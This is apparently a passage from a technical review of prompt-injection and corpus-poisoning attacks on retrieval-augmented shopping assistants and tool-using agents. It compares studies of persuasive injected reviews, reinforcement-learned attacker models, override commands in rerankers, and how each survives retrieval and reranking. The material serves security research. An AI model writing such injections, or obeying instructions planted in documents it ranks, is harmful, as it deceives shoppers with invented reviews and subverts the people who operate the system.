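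Another of their experiments suggests what would happen if every seller used the method. They gave each of the top three products for a query a different kind of added text, either a review, a reasoning text or an optimised string of tokens, and then changed the order of the products. When the first product had the review or the reasoning text, it stayed first in 62 to 75 percent of trials. The original order thus mattered a great deal again once a competitor also had a persuasive text. A small seller at the bottom of the list would benefit mostly while few others used the method, and shoppers would get recommendations based partly on invented reviews.

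Both descriptions can be accurate, since a seller may have an honest complaint about visibility and still deceive shoppers to improve it. The main tests don't measure how far accurate text alone would move a listing in the rankings.

### Training a model to attack

CORE and TAP run a new search for every product. An attacker can instead use reinforcement learning to train one model that writes injections for many tasks. Training takes a lot of work, but the model can then write text for a new task without a long search.

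He et al. studied two such systems, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both target AI agents that use tools, such as an agent that reads email and makes payments. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task, whether or not it also completes the user's. Neither system has to get its text through a retriever or promote a product, so their success rates do not apply to product search, but how they learn to write injections is still relevant.

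For each task, the attacker model writes a group of candidate injections. The trainer puts each one into the data that the target agent reads and gives it a reward $r$ of 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each candidate with the rest of its group:

$$A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes candidates with a positive $A$ more likely and those with a negative $A$ less likely, so over many rounds the model writes more text like the candidates that succeeded. If two of eight candidates succeed, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is 0.43, so each success has an $A$ of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

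Training changes only the attacker model's weights, so the only information it needs from the target is the outcome of each attempt. A developer who tests an agent before release can also start the attacker as a copy of the target. An outsider would have to make many attempts on the target or on a similar model. PISmith's training ran for 250 steps in batches of 64, which means at least 16,000 trial injections.

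### Many successes, few methods

Under this reward, a successful injection earns a 1 whether its trick is familiar or new. He and colleagues argue that this is why trained attackers tend towards mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing variations of a few outputs that work.

PISmith and RL-Hammer were each tested on 560 combinations of a user task and an attack task, with the small open model Qwen3-4B as the target. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75 percent of the combinations and RL-Hammer on 33.39 percent. PISmith also collected more working injections, 7,132 compared with 4,282. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the two were nearly equal, with PISmith at 27.3 percent and RL-Hammer at 25.2 percent.

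The team then used each collection to train the target to resist attacks, either by reinforcement learning or by copying the right actions from recorded examples. They tested the trained agents on 40 new tasks with three attacks not used in training. The table gives the success rate of the most effective of the three, so lower figures mean a safer agent.

| Agent and training method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
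|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copied examples | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copied examples | 12.5% | 15.0% |

In three of the four cases, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because only the first row shows a large difference, 19 of the 40 tasks against 11, and the other three rows differ by one or two tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the team chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates do not apply to agents in general. Still, the results show that a larger collection of successful attacks doesn't reliably produce a safer agent.

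Both systems already had measures to encourage variety. RL-Hammer can reward texts that share few words with each other or lie far apart in an embedding space. Its developers found that the model earned these rewards by changing capitalization and wording or by adding irrelevant text at the front, while still using the same underlying trick. PISmith rewards less predictable word choices, but it reduces that reward once attacks start to succeed and the model has a successful attack to repeat.

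To analyze injections by technique rather than wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced these descriptions to a list of basic techniques and measured how well the list explained a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two of nine rounds. Their own system, PIPETTE, reached about 0.6. It gives an extra reward when an injection succeeds with a technique that isn't yet on the list.

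PIPETTE scores higher partly because it was trained for something close to the measure itself. Another language model assigns the scores, and Help Net Security reports that nobody has checked these scores against human ones. The separate attacks also all came from one method, which imitates chat formatting, so an attacker could score low because it missed that family of tricks, even if it found others. Mode collapse is a plausible explanation for the weak retraining results, but He and colleagues present it as a hypothesis and do not claim it is the only cause.

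Injections in retrieved documents can differ in wording and still use the same method. A language model can write reviews of a thousand products that share few sentences but all persuade the assistant in the same way. CORE makes this more likely because it prescribes the style. The two examples that Jin and colleagues print for an air fryer, one in each style, follow the same five-part outline with nearly identical headings. A test on thousands of such texts covers many products but perhaps only one or two kinds of attack. A filter trained on them might catch nearly all the texts in the test and still miss an injection that follows another outline.

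## What first-stage retrieval lets through

A retriever scores how relevant a document is to a query, regardless of the author's intent. Instructions to the assistant, fake reviews and honest product descriptions all affect the score in the same way, through their words or their effect on the embedding. A document that already ranks for a query will still be retrieved after an injection is added, unless the added text lowers its relevance score too far.

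### How added text changes the score

Suppose a dense retriever gives the boots listing a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the shopper's query, and the seller then adds some text. As a simplification, treat the new embedding as the sum of two vectors, one for the old listing and one for the addition, each of length one so that both have equal weight. With $q$ for the query, $d$ for the listing and $a$ for the addition, the new similarity is

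$$\text{sim}(q,\,d+a)=\frac{q\cdot d+q\cdot a}{\sqrt{2+2\,d\cdot a}}$$

An instruction to praise a coffee chain might have a similarity of 0.10 to the query and 0 to the listing. The edited listing then scores $(0.80+0.10)/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.64. A buyer's account of wearing the boots on wide feet in the rain might have a similarity of 0.75 to the query and 0.60 to the listing, which gives a score of $(0.80+0.75)/\sqrt{3.2}$, or about 0.87. If the tenth-best of the other listings scores 0.70, the coffee instruction pushes the boots out of the top ten, while the buyer's account moves them up.

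The buyer's account raises the score even though its own match to the query, 0.75, is slightly weaker than the listing's. The two texts differ from the query in different ways, and these differences partly cancel in the sum.

The numbers are only illustrative, and a real encoder processes the whole text at once instead of adding up its parts. The length of the addition matters too. If the coffee order had a quarter of the listing's weight, the similarity would stay at about 0.80, so a short off-topic sentence in a long listing may not hurt its ranking. BM25's length penalty has a similar diluting effect.

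### Listings that already rank

Yin and colleagues measured how often attacked product listings stayed in the retriever's top ten. The table gives this rate, averaged over BM25 and the dense retriever, for products that the reranker had ranked tenth or sixth before the attack.

| Attack | Source of the text | Survival, tenth place | Survival, sixth place |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-reason | Language model | 94.8% | 95.3% |
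| CORE-review | Language model | 92.3% | 93.5% |
| TAP (tree search) | Language model | 88.3% | 90.3% |
| SRP | Gradients | 76.8% | 90.8% |
| RAF | Gradients | 76.8% | 90.5% |
| STS | Gradients | 71.3% | 85.0% |
| IOA (instruction override) | Fixed command | 59.3% | 74.5% |

Among the tenth-place targets, retrieval removed about a fifth of all attacked listings and two-fifths of those with the override. Yin and colleagues attribute the override's losses to dilution, because its fixed wording is unrelated to the product. The texts written by language models stick to content that matches the query. CORE-reason texts also tend to repeat the query several times, because the example that guides the auxiliary model encourages it.

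Fluency explains these results less well. Jin and colleagues measured clearly higher perplexity for the reasoning style than for the review style, yet the reasoning style survives retrieval at least as often. Each average covers 400 listings, so the 2.5-point difference between the two CORE styles amounts to ten listings and could be chance. The override is presumably much easier to read than an optimised string, but it has the lowest survival rate.

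Language-model-written text has less of an advantage over gradient-based text when the product starts in sixth place. SRP and RAF survive about as often as TAP there, and only the two CORE styles keep a small lead. The likely reason is that products in tenth place were often close to the retriever's cut-off, where a small loss of relevance is enough to drop them. If a short gradient-based string makes an average-length listing 20 percent longer and contains no query words, the BM25 contribution of a single matching word falls from 0.45 to 0.42. A listing well inside the top ten can lose that much and stay there, but one at the edge may not. Much of the advantage of language-model-written text at this stage therefore depends on how far above the cut-off the document ranked before the attack.

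The choice of retriever seemed to matter little. On the 55 queries common to both samples, Yin and colleagues found a negligible difference between BM25 and dense retrieval in the attacked product's final rank and in how often it reached the generator. The exception was CORE-reason, where the product ranked about 2.2 places higher with dense retrieval and reached the generator about 20 percentage points more often.

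However, those tests did not compare retrieval survival, and 55 queries are too few to rule out a moderate effect. In the full samples, the override survived in tenth place 68 percent of the time with dense retrieval and 50.5 percent with BM25. In sixth place, it survived 81.5 and 67.5 percent of the time, respectively. The gap may be partly due to the two samples having mostly different queries, and partly to BM25's length penalty.

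### Harmful and harmless additions

The product tests did not include harmless text of the same length as the seven attacks, so they cannot show whether a malicious instruction affects retrieval in any way beyond its relevance. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* makes this comparison using 623 queries from two public test collections, SciFact (scientific claims) and NFCorpus (medical questions). For each query, the researchers planted five documents that began with the query. Some contained nothing else, some continued with a standard injection payload, and others continued with harmless text from the same collection.

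With BM25, the planted documents reduced ranking quality almost equally whether the query was followed by an injection or harmless text. The team also tested BGE-small, a smaller relative of the dense retriever in the product study. When the planted documents contained only the query, at least one of the five reached the top ten for every query. With the injection attached, this still happened for every SciFact query and 98.8 percent of NFCorpus queries.

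Latent semantic analysis, an older method that compares texts by which words tend to occur together, was more sensitive to what followed the query. On NFCorpus, it placed planted documents in the top ten 13.3 percentage points more often with an injection than with harmless text. The harmless additions also changed the rankings, so the difference may come from the particular words in each text, and the paper does not conclude that the method responds to instructions as such.

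These planted documents contained the exact query, which an attacker would usually have to guess. The paper therefore also tested documents with only a few of the query's words, using a hybrid retriever that merges the results of BM25 and latent semantic analysis. For 162 longer SciFact queries, at least one of five planted documents reached the top ten 39.5 percent of the time when they contained two randomly chosen query words, and 89.5 percent of the time when they contained four. On average, four words made up about 40 percent of a query's meaningful words. A single planted document would probably succeed less often.

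A seller can easily write text that shares some words with a shopper's query without having seen the query. A believable review of waterproof boots for wide feet, for example, will probably contain "waterproof", "boots" and "wide".

### New documents and their competition

An attacker who plants a new document has no existing rank to preserve. Chang and colleagues tested planted documents in 11 public collections on subjects such as finance, medicine and fact-checking. They took 100 queries from each collection, planted one malicious text per query and checked whether it reached the top five. The text was an instruction to give a fixed answer to every question and was unrelated to the query's subject.

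The retriever never returned the plain version on any of the 11 collections. After the team added retrieval-oriented wording, which was not natural prose, the retriever returned the text almost every time on seven of them. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of debate arguments, were harder, but success there typically exceeded 80 percent with enough added wording. In one test, the added wording raised the similarity between attack texts and the query from around −0.1 to as much as 0.76.

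Near-perfect retrieval was possible on all eight embedding models the team tried on the finance collection, including commercial ones. But wording fitted to one model did not always work on another. In the worst reported case, text fitted to a small Qwen model was retrieved only 10 percent of the time on OpenAI's model. The attacker therefore benefits from knowing which embedding model the target uses.

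Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between collections to what they call corpus competition. For a search that returns the top five documents, this is the similarity between the query and the fifth-best clean document, which a planted text must exceed to be retrieved. Corpus competition averaged about 0.64 on NFCorpus, where the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for queries on which the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those on which it failed.

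The number of documents mattered much less. FEVER, with 5.4 million documents, was about as easy to attack as NFCorpus, with 36,000. A large collection can contain fewer good answers to a particular question than a small one. In an online shop, a planted listing would probably face much stronger competition in a search for hiking boots than in a search for an unusual spare part.

Corpus competition partly restates the retrieval rule, so attacks are bound to fail more often where competition is high. The useful finding is that the attack's own score did not rise enough to make up for stronger competition. A defender can also measure competition before any attack to see which queries have few good answers.

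These experiments covered only retrieval by embedding. Many systems use hybrid search, which combines embeddings with BM25 keyword matching, and text fitted to an embedding model may contain few of the query's words. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested pairs of gradient-optimised documents on a collection of security questions and answers. Embedding search placed both documents in its top five in 19 of 50 attacks, while hybrid search did so in none. With only 50 attacks, the true success rate against hybrid search could be as high as about 6 percent. When Thornton optimised the documents for both kinds of search, 20 to 44 percent of attacks succeeded. Hybrid search also failed to keep the documents out of the results on a sample of Wikipedia articles.

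Hybrid search should be less effective against on-topic prose, which can match a query in both words and meaning. In the product tests, the two CORE styles survived 89.5 to 99.5 percent of the time, depending on the retriever and position, so combining BM25 and embeddings would probably remove few of them.

### Why one study finds 59 percent and the other finds zero

Yin and colleagues found that an off-topic command got through retrieval in 59 percent of tenth-place listings, while Chang and colleagues found that one never did. Both results are consistent with the cosine example. On its own, the coffee order has a similarity of 0.10 to the boots query and would rank below almost any listing for boots. The boots listing with the order attached scores 0.64, which is lower than the listing would score alone but much higher than the order does.

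The studies also use different collections, embedding models and cutoffs, with one accepting any document in the top ten and the other only the top five. These differences affect the exact rates but could hardly explain a gap this large. In practice, a seller who edits an established listing can add some irrelevant text and still have it retrieved, whereas someone who plants a new page has to make the page itself relevant.

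A new page can also become relevant through ordinary writing. The PoisonedRAG passages are the closest example so far, since the retriever still returned nearly all of them after Kumar and Sahaym removed the copied question. But those passages answer factual questions. The retrieval rate for a new product listing would depend on how many similar products the shop already sells.

### Do retrievers favour machine-written text?

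Injections written by language models would have a further advantage if retrievers ranked machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning, a preference researchers call source bias. Early studies found this bias in several neural retrievers, and later work has tried to explain it.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Perplexity Trap* that retrievers give higher scores to text with low perplexity. They had a language model rewrite documents with different amounts of randomness, which changed how predictable the wording was but largely kept the meaning. On three datasets, the retriever ANCE gave the more predictable versions higher average scores, with correlations stronger than −0.8 between perplexity and score. But these correlations compare group averages, which can show a strong pattern even when individual documents vary a great deal.

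The team also estimated how perplexity affects a document's score for six retrievers on three datasets. Higher perplexity significantly lowered the score in 10 of the 18 combinations, but for only one of the six retrievers on a collection of scientific papers. Wang and colleagues call the effect relatively weak. They also assume that machine authorship can affect a document's score only through perplexity. If machine-written text differs in other ways that affect the score, such as vocabulary, the method wrongly attributes those effects to perplexity.

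Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original source bias and looked for its origin. They compared models before and after training on MS MARCO, because every retriever that showed the bias had been trained on it. They measured bias as the search-quality score for human versions minus the score for machine versions, as a percentage of the average of the two, so positive values favour human text. Before the training, the retriever Contriever scored +19.9 on SciFact and +17.7 on a set of general-knowledge questions. Afterwards, it scored −25.5 and −22.6.

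At the top rank, training on MS MARCO shifted results towards machine-written text in only five of the eight combinations of model and dataset, although the paper concludes that the shift is consistent. The other three had very strongly favoured machine-written text before training, and training weakened that preference in two and slightly reversed it in the third. After training, seven of the eight favoured machine-written text.

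Perplexity did not explain the preferences. Xion and Nejdl took pairs of human and machine-written passages with the same meaning and checked whether the retriever gave a higher score to the passage with lower perplexity, meaning the one more predictable to the retriever. It did so in about half the pairs, as expected by chance, and in only 42.2 percent for one version of Contriever on SciFact.

The broadest test so far supports the explanation that retrievers learn to prefer machine-written text in training. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on human relevance labels favoured machine-written text on every dataset, though some differences were not statistically significant. General-purpose embedding models and models trained without labels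 gave mixed results.

The team traces the preference to the labels. In MS MARCO, passages that annotators marked as relevant tend to have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever trained on the labels can learn to reward those features as well as relevance. But perplexity alone has very little influence on individual scores. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, its correlation with the score was between −0.021 and −0.033, which means it accounts for at most about 0.1 percent of the variation.

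Source bias is therefore unlikely to explain why so many of the CORE texts survived. The dense retriever in the product study belongs to the BGE family, and the BGE model that Huang and colleagues tested favoured machine-written text on seven datasets and human text on the other seven. The retrieval-oriented wording in Chang and colleagues' study was not natural prose, yet it was retrieved almost every time on most collections. A slight preference for machine-written text could decide which of two similar documents ranks higher, but it could not make up for a large difference in relevance.

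Whether word-matching retrievers favour human-written or machine-written documents depends on who wrote the query. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, had language models rewrite both the documents and the queries from eight datasets. BM25 and three similar methods tended to rank human-written documents higher when people had written the queries, and machine-written documents higher when a language model had rephrased them. These methods score documents by the words they share with the query, and two texts written by language models are more likely to share words.

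Injections written by language models could have an advantage when an assistant rephrases the user's question before searching, because a passage that covers the topic in varied language should depend less on the exact wording of the search. Rephrasing makes copied queries less reliable. In agent tests by Chang and colleagues, the assistant often reworded the request, and in one task a malicious email that began with the user's original query reached the top five results only 56 percent of the time.

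## What reranking does to injected documents

An injected document that passes retrieval must still rank high enough among the candidates to be included in the generator's input. The reranker processes each candidate's full text together with the query, so it can filter out poor matches that a single embedding doesn't reveal. But if the reranker is a general language model, the injected text becomes part of its prompt, and the model may follow the instructions in it.

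### Rerankers that output only a score

A cross-encoder runs the network separately for each candidate and returns only a relevance score. *Transforming LLMs into Efficient Cross-Encoders via Knowledge Distillation for RAG Reranking* (2026) names these separate runs as the main limit of cross-encoders. Planted text can affect such a model only by changing the score. An instruction to list the boots first has no direct effect, since the model doesn't write a list. An invented review criticising rival boots also loses some of its force, because the model never compares the listing with its rivals.

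Attackers can still raise a document's relevance score. In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) studied monoT5, a reranker that receives the query and document in a short template and uses the probability that the next word is "true" as its score. They added words from the template to passages without targeting a particular query. On the base version of monoT5, repeating one of these words five times at the start of passages moved them up by an average of 64 places among 1,000 candidates. The largest version was much harder to influence this way, and BM25 was unaffected. On the base and large versions, adding words that described the passage as irrelevant helped its ranking more than adding words that described it as relevant, so the model was not simply accepting the passage's description of its own relevance.

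The team also had language models rewrite passages to include such words, which makes the manipulation harder to detect. In their worked example, a passage selling flea remedies started with a relevance probability of 0.11. Rewriting raised it to 0.33, less than the 0.46 reached with crude repetition.

Attackers can also adapt fluent planted passages to a particular reranker. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) used gradients to adjust relevant passages while limiting their perplexity, and had a language model add a sentence containing a false answer. The passages reached the top ten for 84.6 percent of general-knowledge questions. Reranking was one of the defences, and adapting the passages to the reranker raised the top-ten rate back up by 6.2 points.

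### An irrelevant sentence in a relevant passage

An accurate reranker should score a passage lower when part of it is off topic. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested this on web-search questions from two editions of a public search competition. They compared five embedding retrievers, four rerankers that score one passage at a time, and two language-model judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, which rate a passage's relevance from 0 to 3.

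One attack copied the query into a randomly chosen passage. Another inserted a random, unrelated sentence into the passage that the model under test ranked highest for the query. A variant of the second attack used passages that GPT-4o had written to answer the query perfectly. For retrievers and rerankers, an attack succeeded if the passage reached the top five. For the judges, the table counts a rating of 2 or 3 as a success. All insertions are at the start of the passage.

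| Model | Query in a random passage | Random sentence in the best existing passage | Random sentence in a 100-word GPT-4o passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrievers | 0–18.4% | 33.2–66.4% | 37.5–72.6% |
| Rerankers | 8.5–36.9% | 42.1–74.4% | 64.9–84.1% |
| GPT-4o judge | 0% | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B judge | 1.4% | 59.5% | 95.3% |

The two judges almost always rejected a random passage with the query attached, but it fooled the rerankers more often. An unrelated sentence inside a relevant passage, however, got through most of the time. A second random sentence lowered that rate to 29.1–55.9 percent for the rerankers, but GPT-4o gave slightly more perfect ratings with two sentences than with one. Passages stayed in the rerankers' top five more often when the sentence was at the end (88 to 97 percent of the time) than when it was at the start.

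The existing passages started in first place, so these figures measure how well a passage keeps a high rank. The retriever and reranker rows are also hard to compare directly, because the retrievers searched the whole collection while the rerankers ranked the passage among 100 candidates that BM25 had already found.

Machine-written passages raised the top-five rate for every reranker, by about 10 to 23 points. Tamber and Lin suggest that such passages are more coherent and complete than those in the collection. The first-place rate rose much more, from at most 7.2 percent to between 25.2 and 54.2 percent, but the comparison is uneven because an altered copy of an existing passage has to outrank its clean original and a newly written passage does not. GPT-4o's near-perfect ratings are also weak evidence of how other judges would rate the passages, because GPT-4o wrote them.

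The rerankers seem to judge a passage by its topic and largely ignore what else it contains. When Tamber and Lin replaced the random sentences with potentially hateful ones of similar length, all four rerankers placed the passages in the top five slightly more often. The inserted sentences were not rephrased to fit, so these tests provide little evidence about text that a language model has blended into its surroundings. The tests also included no listwise rerankers.

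### Rerankers that follow instructions

In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that language models tend to obey the documents they rank because of two kinds of confusion. The model may fail to tell where a document ends and its instructions begin, and it may drop its original criteria when a planted instruction contradicts them. The study did not test these explanations by examining the model's internal workings.

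They tried two override commands. One replaces the ranking task with a different task, and the other keeps the task but redefines relevance so that the attacked passage wins. The override in the product study is the second kind.

Yin, Wang and colleagues, who also ran the product study, had already examined both commands in more detail. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (February 2026) repeated the experiments on more models. It covered pairwise ranking (the model chooses between two passages), setwise ranking (it picks the best of a small set) and listwise ranking, but not rerankers that score passages individually. Its findings about rerankers, like those of *The Ranking Blind Spot*, concern only override commands and may not hold for persuasive reviews.

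Larger models were generally easier to hijack. In pairwise tests with the command that redefines relevance, the attack succeeded 3 percent of the time on Qwen3-1.7B, 8 percent on Qwen3-8B and 98 percent on Qwen3-14B. GPT-4.1-mini chose the attacked passage every time. A model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better. One exception to the trend was the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on which the attack succeeded 75 percent of the time.

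Architecture made a bigger difference. Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning that they interpret each token using only the tokens before it. An encoder-decoder model interprets each input token using the tokens on both sides of it, then writes its answer. In the table, attack success is the average over both commands, both placements (the start and end of the passage), and pairwise and setwise ranking. Ranking quality is nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten.

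| Model | Architecture | Attack success | Quality, clean | Quality, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large (0.8B) | Encoder-decoder | 3% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Decoder-only | 70% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Decoder-only | 7% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | Encoder-decoder | 3% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Decoder-only | 56% | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Decoder-only | 46% | 0.67 | 0.41 |
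| Qwen3-32B | Decoder-only | 89% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 92% | 0.74 | 0.15 |

Gemma-3-1B looks robust only because it barely works as a reranker. Even without injections, it ranks documents far worse than BM25, which scored 0.51. The two Flan-T5 models, in contrast, rank well and almost never follow the injected commands. The mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, was about as vulnerable as an ordinary model of similar size.

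Yin and colleagues recommend encoder-decoder models for more secure ranking. The evidence that the architecture is responsible is thin, since Flan-T5 is the only such family they tested and its training also differs from that of the newer models. Flan-T5 could not produce valid listwise rankings even from clean passages, so its listwise attack rate of zero reflects a formatting failure. A model that resists injected commands can also still be manipulated in other ways. MonoT5, another encoder-decoder model, failed to resist both added template words and off-topic sentences.

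The drop in ranking quality comes from an extreme test, under conditions the team calls unrealistic. The team planted commands in every irrelevant document among 100 candidates, and average quality across 15 models fell from 0.66 to 0.29. A seller controls one or a few listings and usually doesn't know which competitors the shop considers irrelevant.

### Adding a reranker to a fixed list

In the product study, Yin and colleagues measured the effect of reranking by using the same ten products in three set-ups and attacking the one the retriever had ranked tenth. The generator received all ten products in their original order in the first set-up, all ten as reranked by Qwen3-8B in the second, and only the reranker's top five in the third.

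Reranking helped the attacker. With all ten products still available, generation success rose by an average of 25.5 percentage points for the override and the three attacks written by language models. These attacks moved their product to about third place on average. The gradient-based attacks gained only 4.5 points, and their average ranks were between seventh and eighth.

The generator received the same products in the first two set-ups, so the entire increase came from their order. An injection that makes the reranker rank its document higher also moves that document up in the generator's prompt, and the generator tends to recommend the products listed first.

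Cutting the list to five reversed some of this gain. Average success across all seven attacks fell by 4.6 points from the second set-up to the third. The override lost only half a point because it usually got its product into the top five. TAP, the tree-search attack, lost 17.0 points and ended 5.8 points below its success rate without a reranker. It often left its product between sixth and tenth place, so the generator could choose it from the full list but not from the shortened one.

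A reranker that only reorders a list can make an attack more effective. Reranking protects mainly by discarding the lower half of the list, which works only when the injected text does not raise its document's rank.

### Where the document stands in the list

Input order affects the reranker as well as the generator. To separate this effect from differences between products, Yin and colleagues swapped the attacked product between the sixth and tenth slots of the same list, leaving the other eight products in place. They gave each version to the reranker and, separately, directly to the generator, then checked whether the attacked product came out in the top three. The table gives the results for products that had ranked tenth before the attack.

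| Attack | Reranker, slot 6 | Reranker, slot 10 | Generator, slot 6 | Generator, slot 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-reason | 42.8% | 58.8% | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| CORE-review | 43.5% | 61.5% | 40.2% | 30.2% |
| TAP | 40.0% | 57.8% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Instruction override | 31.2% | 66.2% | 13.0% | 11.0% |

Placing attacked products in the later slot helped them with the reranker but hurt them with the generator. For CORE-reason products that had ranked sixth before the attack, moving from slot 6 to slot 10 raised the reranker's rate from 54.8 to 71.5 percent and lowered the generator's from 62.0 to 50.2 percent.

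In a working pipeline, these opposite position biases can both help the attacker. A listing near the bottom of the retriever's results benefits from its late position during reranking. If the reranker moves it to the top, it also benefits from its early position in the generator's prompt.

The override gained the most from the later slot, at 35 points. It sits at the end of its listing, so in the tenth slot it is almost the last thing the model reads before the final request to rank the products. The February study found a similar effect within passages, where commands at the end damaged setwise rankings more than commands at the start for 14 of the 15 models. But the swap test covered only one model and two slots. It also included no unaltered products, so it cannot show whether the preference for the later slot is specific to attacked text.

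The table also shows that testing only one stage can be misleading. The override, starting from the tenth slot, reached the reranker's top three in two-thirds of cases but the generator's top three in only 11 percent. TAP did better with the generator than with the reranker.

### How many attacked listings reach the generator

The table shows the reranking exposure Yin and colleagues measured, which is the share of all attacked listings that were in the reranker's top five. It covers products that ranked tenth before the attack, in the frozen and end-to-end tests.

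| Attack | BM25, frozen | BM25, end to end | Dense, frozen | Dense, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-reason | 60.0% | 62.5% | 65.0% | 72.5% |
| CORE-review | 63.0% | 61.0% | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| TAP | 59.5% | 40.5% | 60.5% | 45.5% |
| Instruction override | 65.0% | 15.5% | 73.5% | 25.5% |
| SRP | 4.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| RAF | 3.5% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 4.0% |
| STS | 5.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% |

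On the frozen list, the override matches or beats every attack written by a language model. In the end-to-end test, CORE-reason reaches the generator about three to four times as often as the override. The gradient-based attacks rarely reach the generator in either test. They were built to change the generator's answer, and that effect did not carry over to a listwise ranking prompt on the same model.

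Losses at retrieval explain only part of the override's decline. The reranker promoted only 31 percent of the listings that survived retrieval with BM25 and 38 percent with dense retrieval (exposure divided by retrieval survival), about half the rates in the frozen test. Position probably explains much of the difference, because the frozen test always put these listings in the tenth slot, where the override works best, while re-indexing could put them in any of the ten slots.

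The same calculation gives 69 and 74 percent for CORE-reason, slightly more than on the frozen list, even though CORE-reason also did better in slot 10 than in slot 6. Its texts repeat the query, which can move a listing towards the top of the retriever's results, and the swap test did not measure how the reranker treats the first few slots.

The override might work better on a more capable reranker. In the February study's listwise tests, the command that redefines relevance put its passage first in 38 percent of cases on Qwen3-8B, the model used in the product study, and in 97 percent on Qwen3-14B. But a reranker can promote only what the retriever returns, so even if it followed every override, exposure would reach only 50.5 percent with BM25 and 68 percent with dense retrieval, below the rates CORE-reason has already reached.

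Products that started in sixth place had to rise only one place to reach the generator's input. CORE-reason got 76 percent of them there with BM25 and 86 percent with dense retrieval, compared with 40.5 and 43.5 percent for the override. The gradient-based attacks moved up between 4.5 and 16 percent. Some of those small gains may be ordinary reshuffling around the cut-off, which can't be ruled out without harmless edits for comparison.

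## Success rates through the whole pipeline

An attack succeeds end to end only if the attacked listing reaches the generator's input and the generator then includes it among the three products it recommends. In tests by Yin and colleagues, this success rate ranges from 0.5 to 75.5 percent, depending on the attack, the retriever and the product's rank before the attack.

The table covers products that ranked tenth before the attack. Each figure is an average over BM25 and dense retrieval, for a total of 400 listings. In the direct test, the generator received all ten products without reranking, with the attacked one last. In the frozen test, the reranker sorted the same ten products and passed five to the generator. The end-to-end test also ran retrieval again.

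| Attack | Direct to generator | Frozen list, reranked | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-reason | 30.5% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| CORE-review | 30.2% | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| TAP | 77.5% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| Instruction override | 11.0% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| RAF | 2.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| SRP | 1.2% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| STS | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

Across this whole pipeline, the three attacks written by language models succeeded 46.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 14.8 percent for the override and 1.3 percent for the gradient-based attacks.

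The gradient-based strings did as badly when the generator received them directly as they did through the whole pipeline, so they barely affected even the stage they were designed for, possibly because the generator's prompt differs from the one in earlier studies of these attacks. This weakens Yin and colleagues' explanation that the attacks failed because of retrieval losses and a reranker that the strings were not built to influence. The test therefore doesn't show how well a string that does sway the generator would survive retrieval and reranking.

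### Whether earlier tests overstated the threat

Based on the difference between the frozen and end-to-end success rates, Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overstated the success of these attacks. The end-to-end rate is lower than the frozen rate by 28.8 percentage points for the override, 16.5 for TAP and 8.3 for CORE-review, but 4.0 points higher for CORE-reason. Their introduction gives an average drop of 13.8 percent for the effective attacks, which does not match these results. The unweighted mean drop across these four attacks is 12.4 points, or 24 percent of the frozen rate, and the mean for the three written by language models is 6.9 points.

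Earlier studies had no reranker, so the direct test is closer to their method. Compared with the direct test, the full pipeline lowers TAP's success rate by 37 percentage points but raises CORE-reason's by 23, CORE-review's by about 17 and the override's by about 4. The average over all seven attacks is 21.9 percent in the direct test and 22.7 percent in the full pipeline. Retrieval removed some attacked listings and reranking moved others up, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The comparison is not exact, because the generator chose from ten products in the direct test and from five in the full pipeline.

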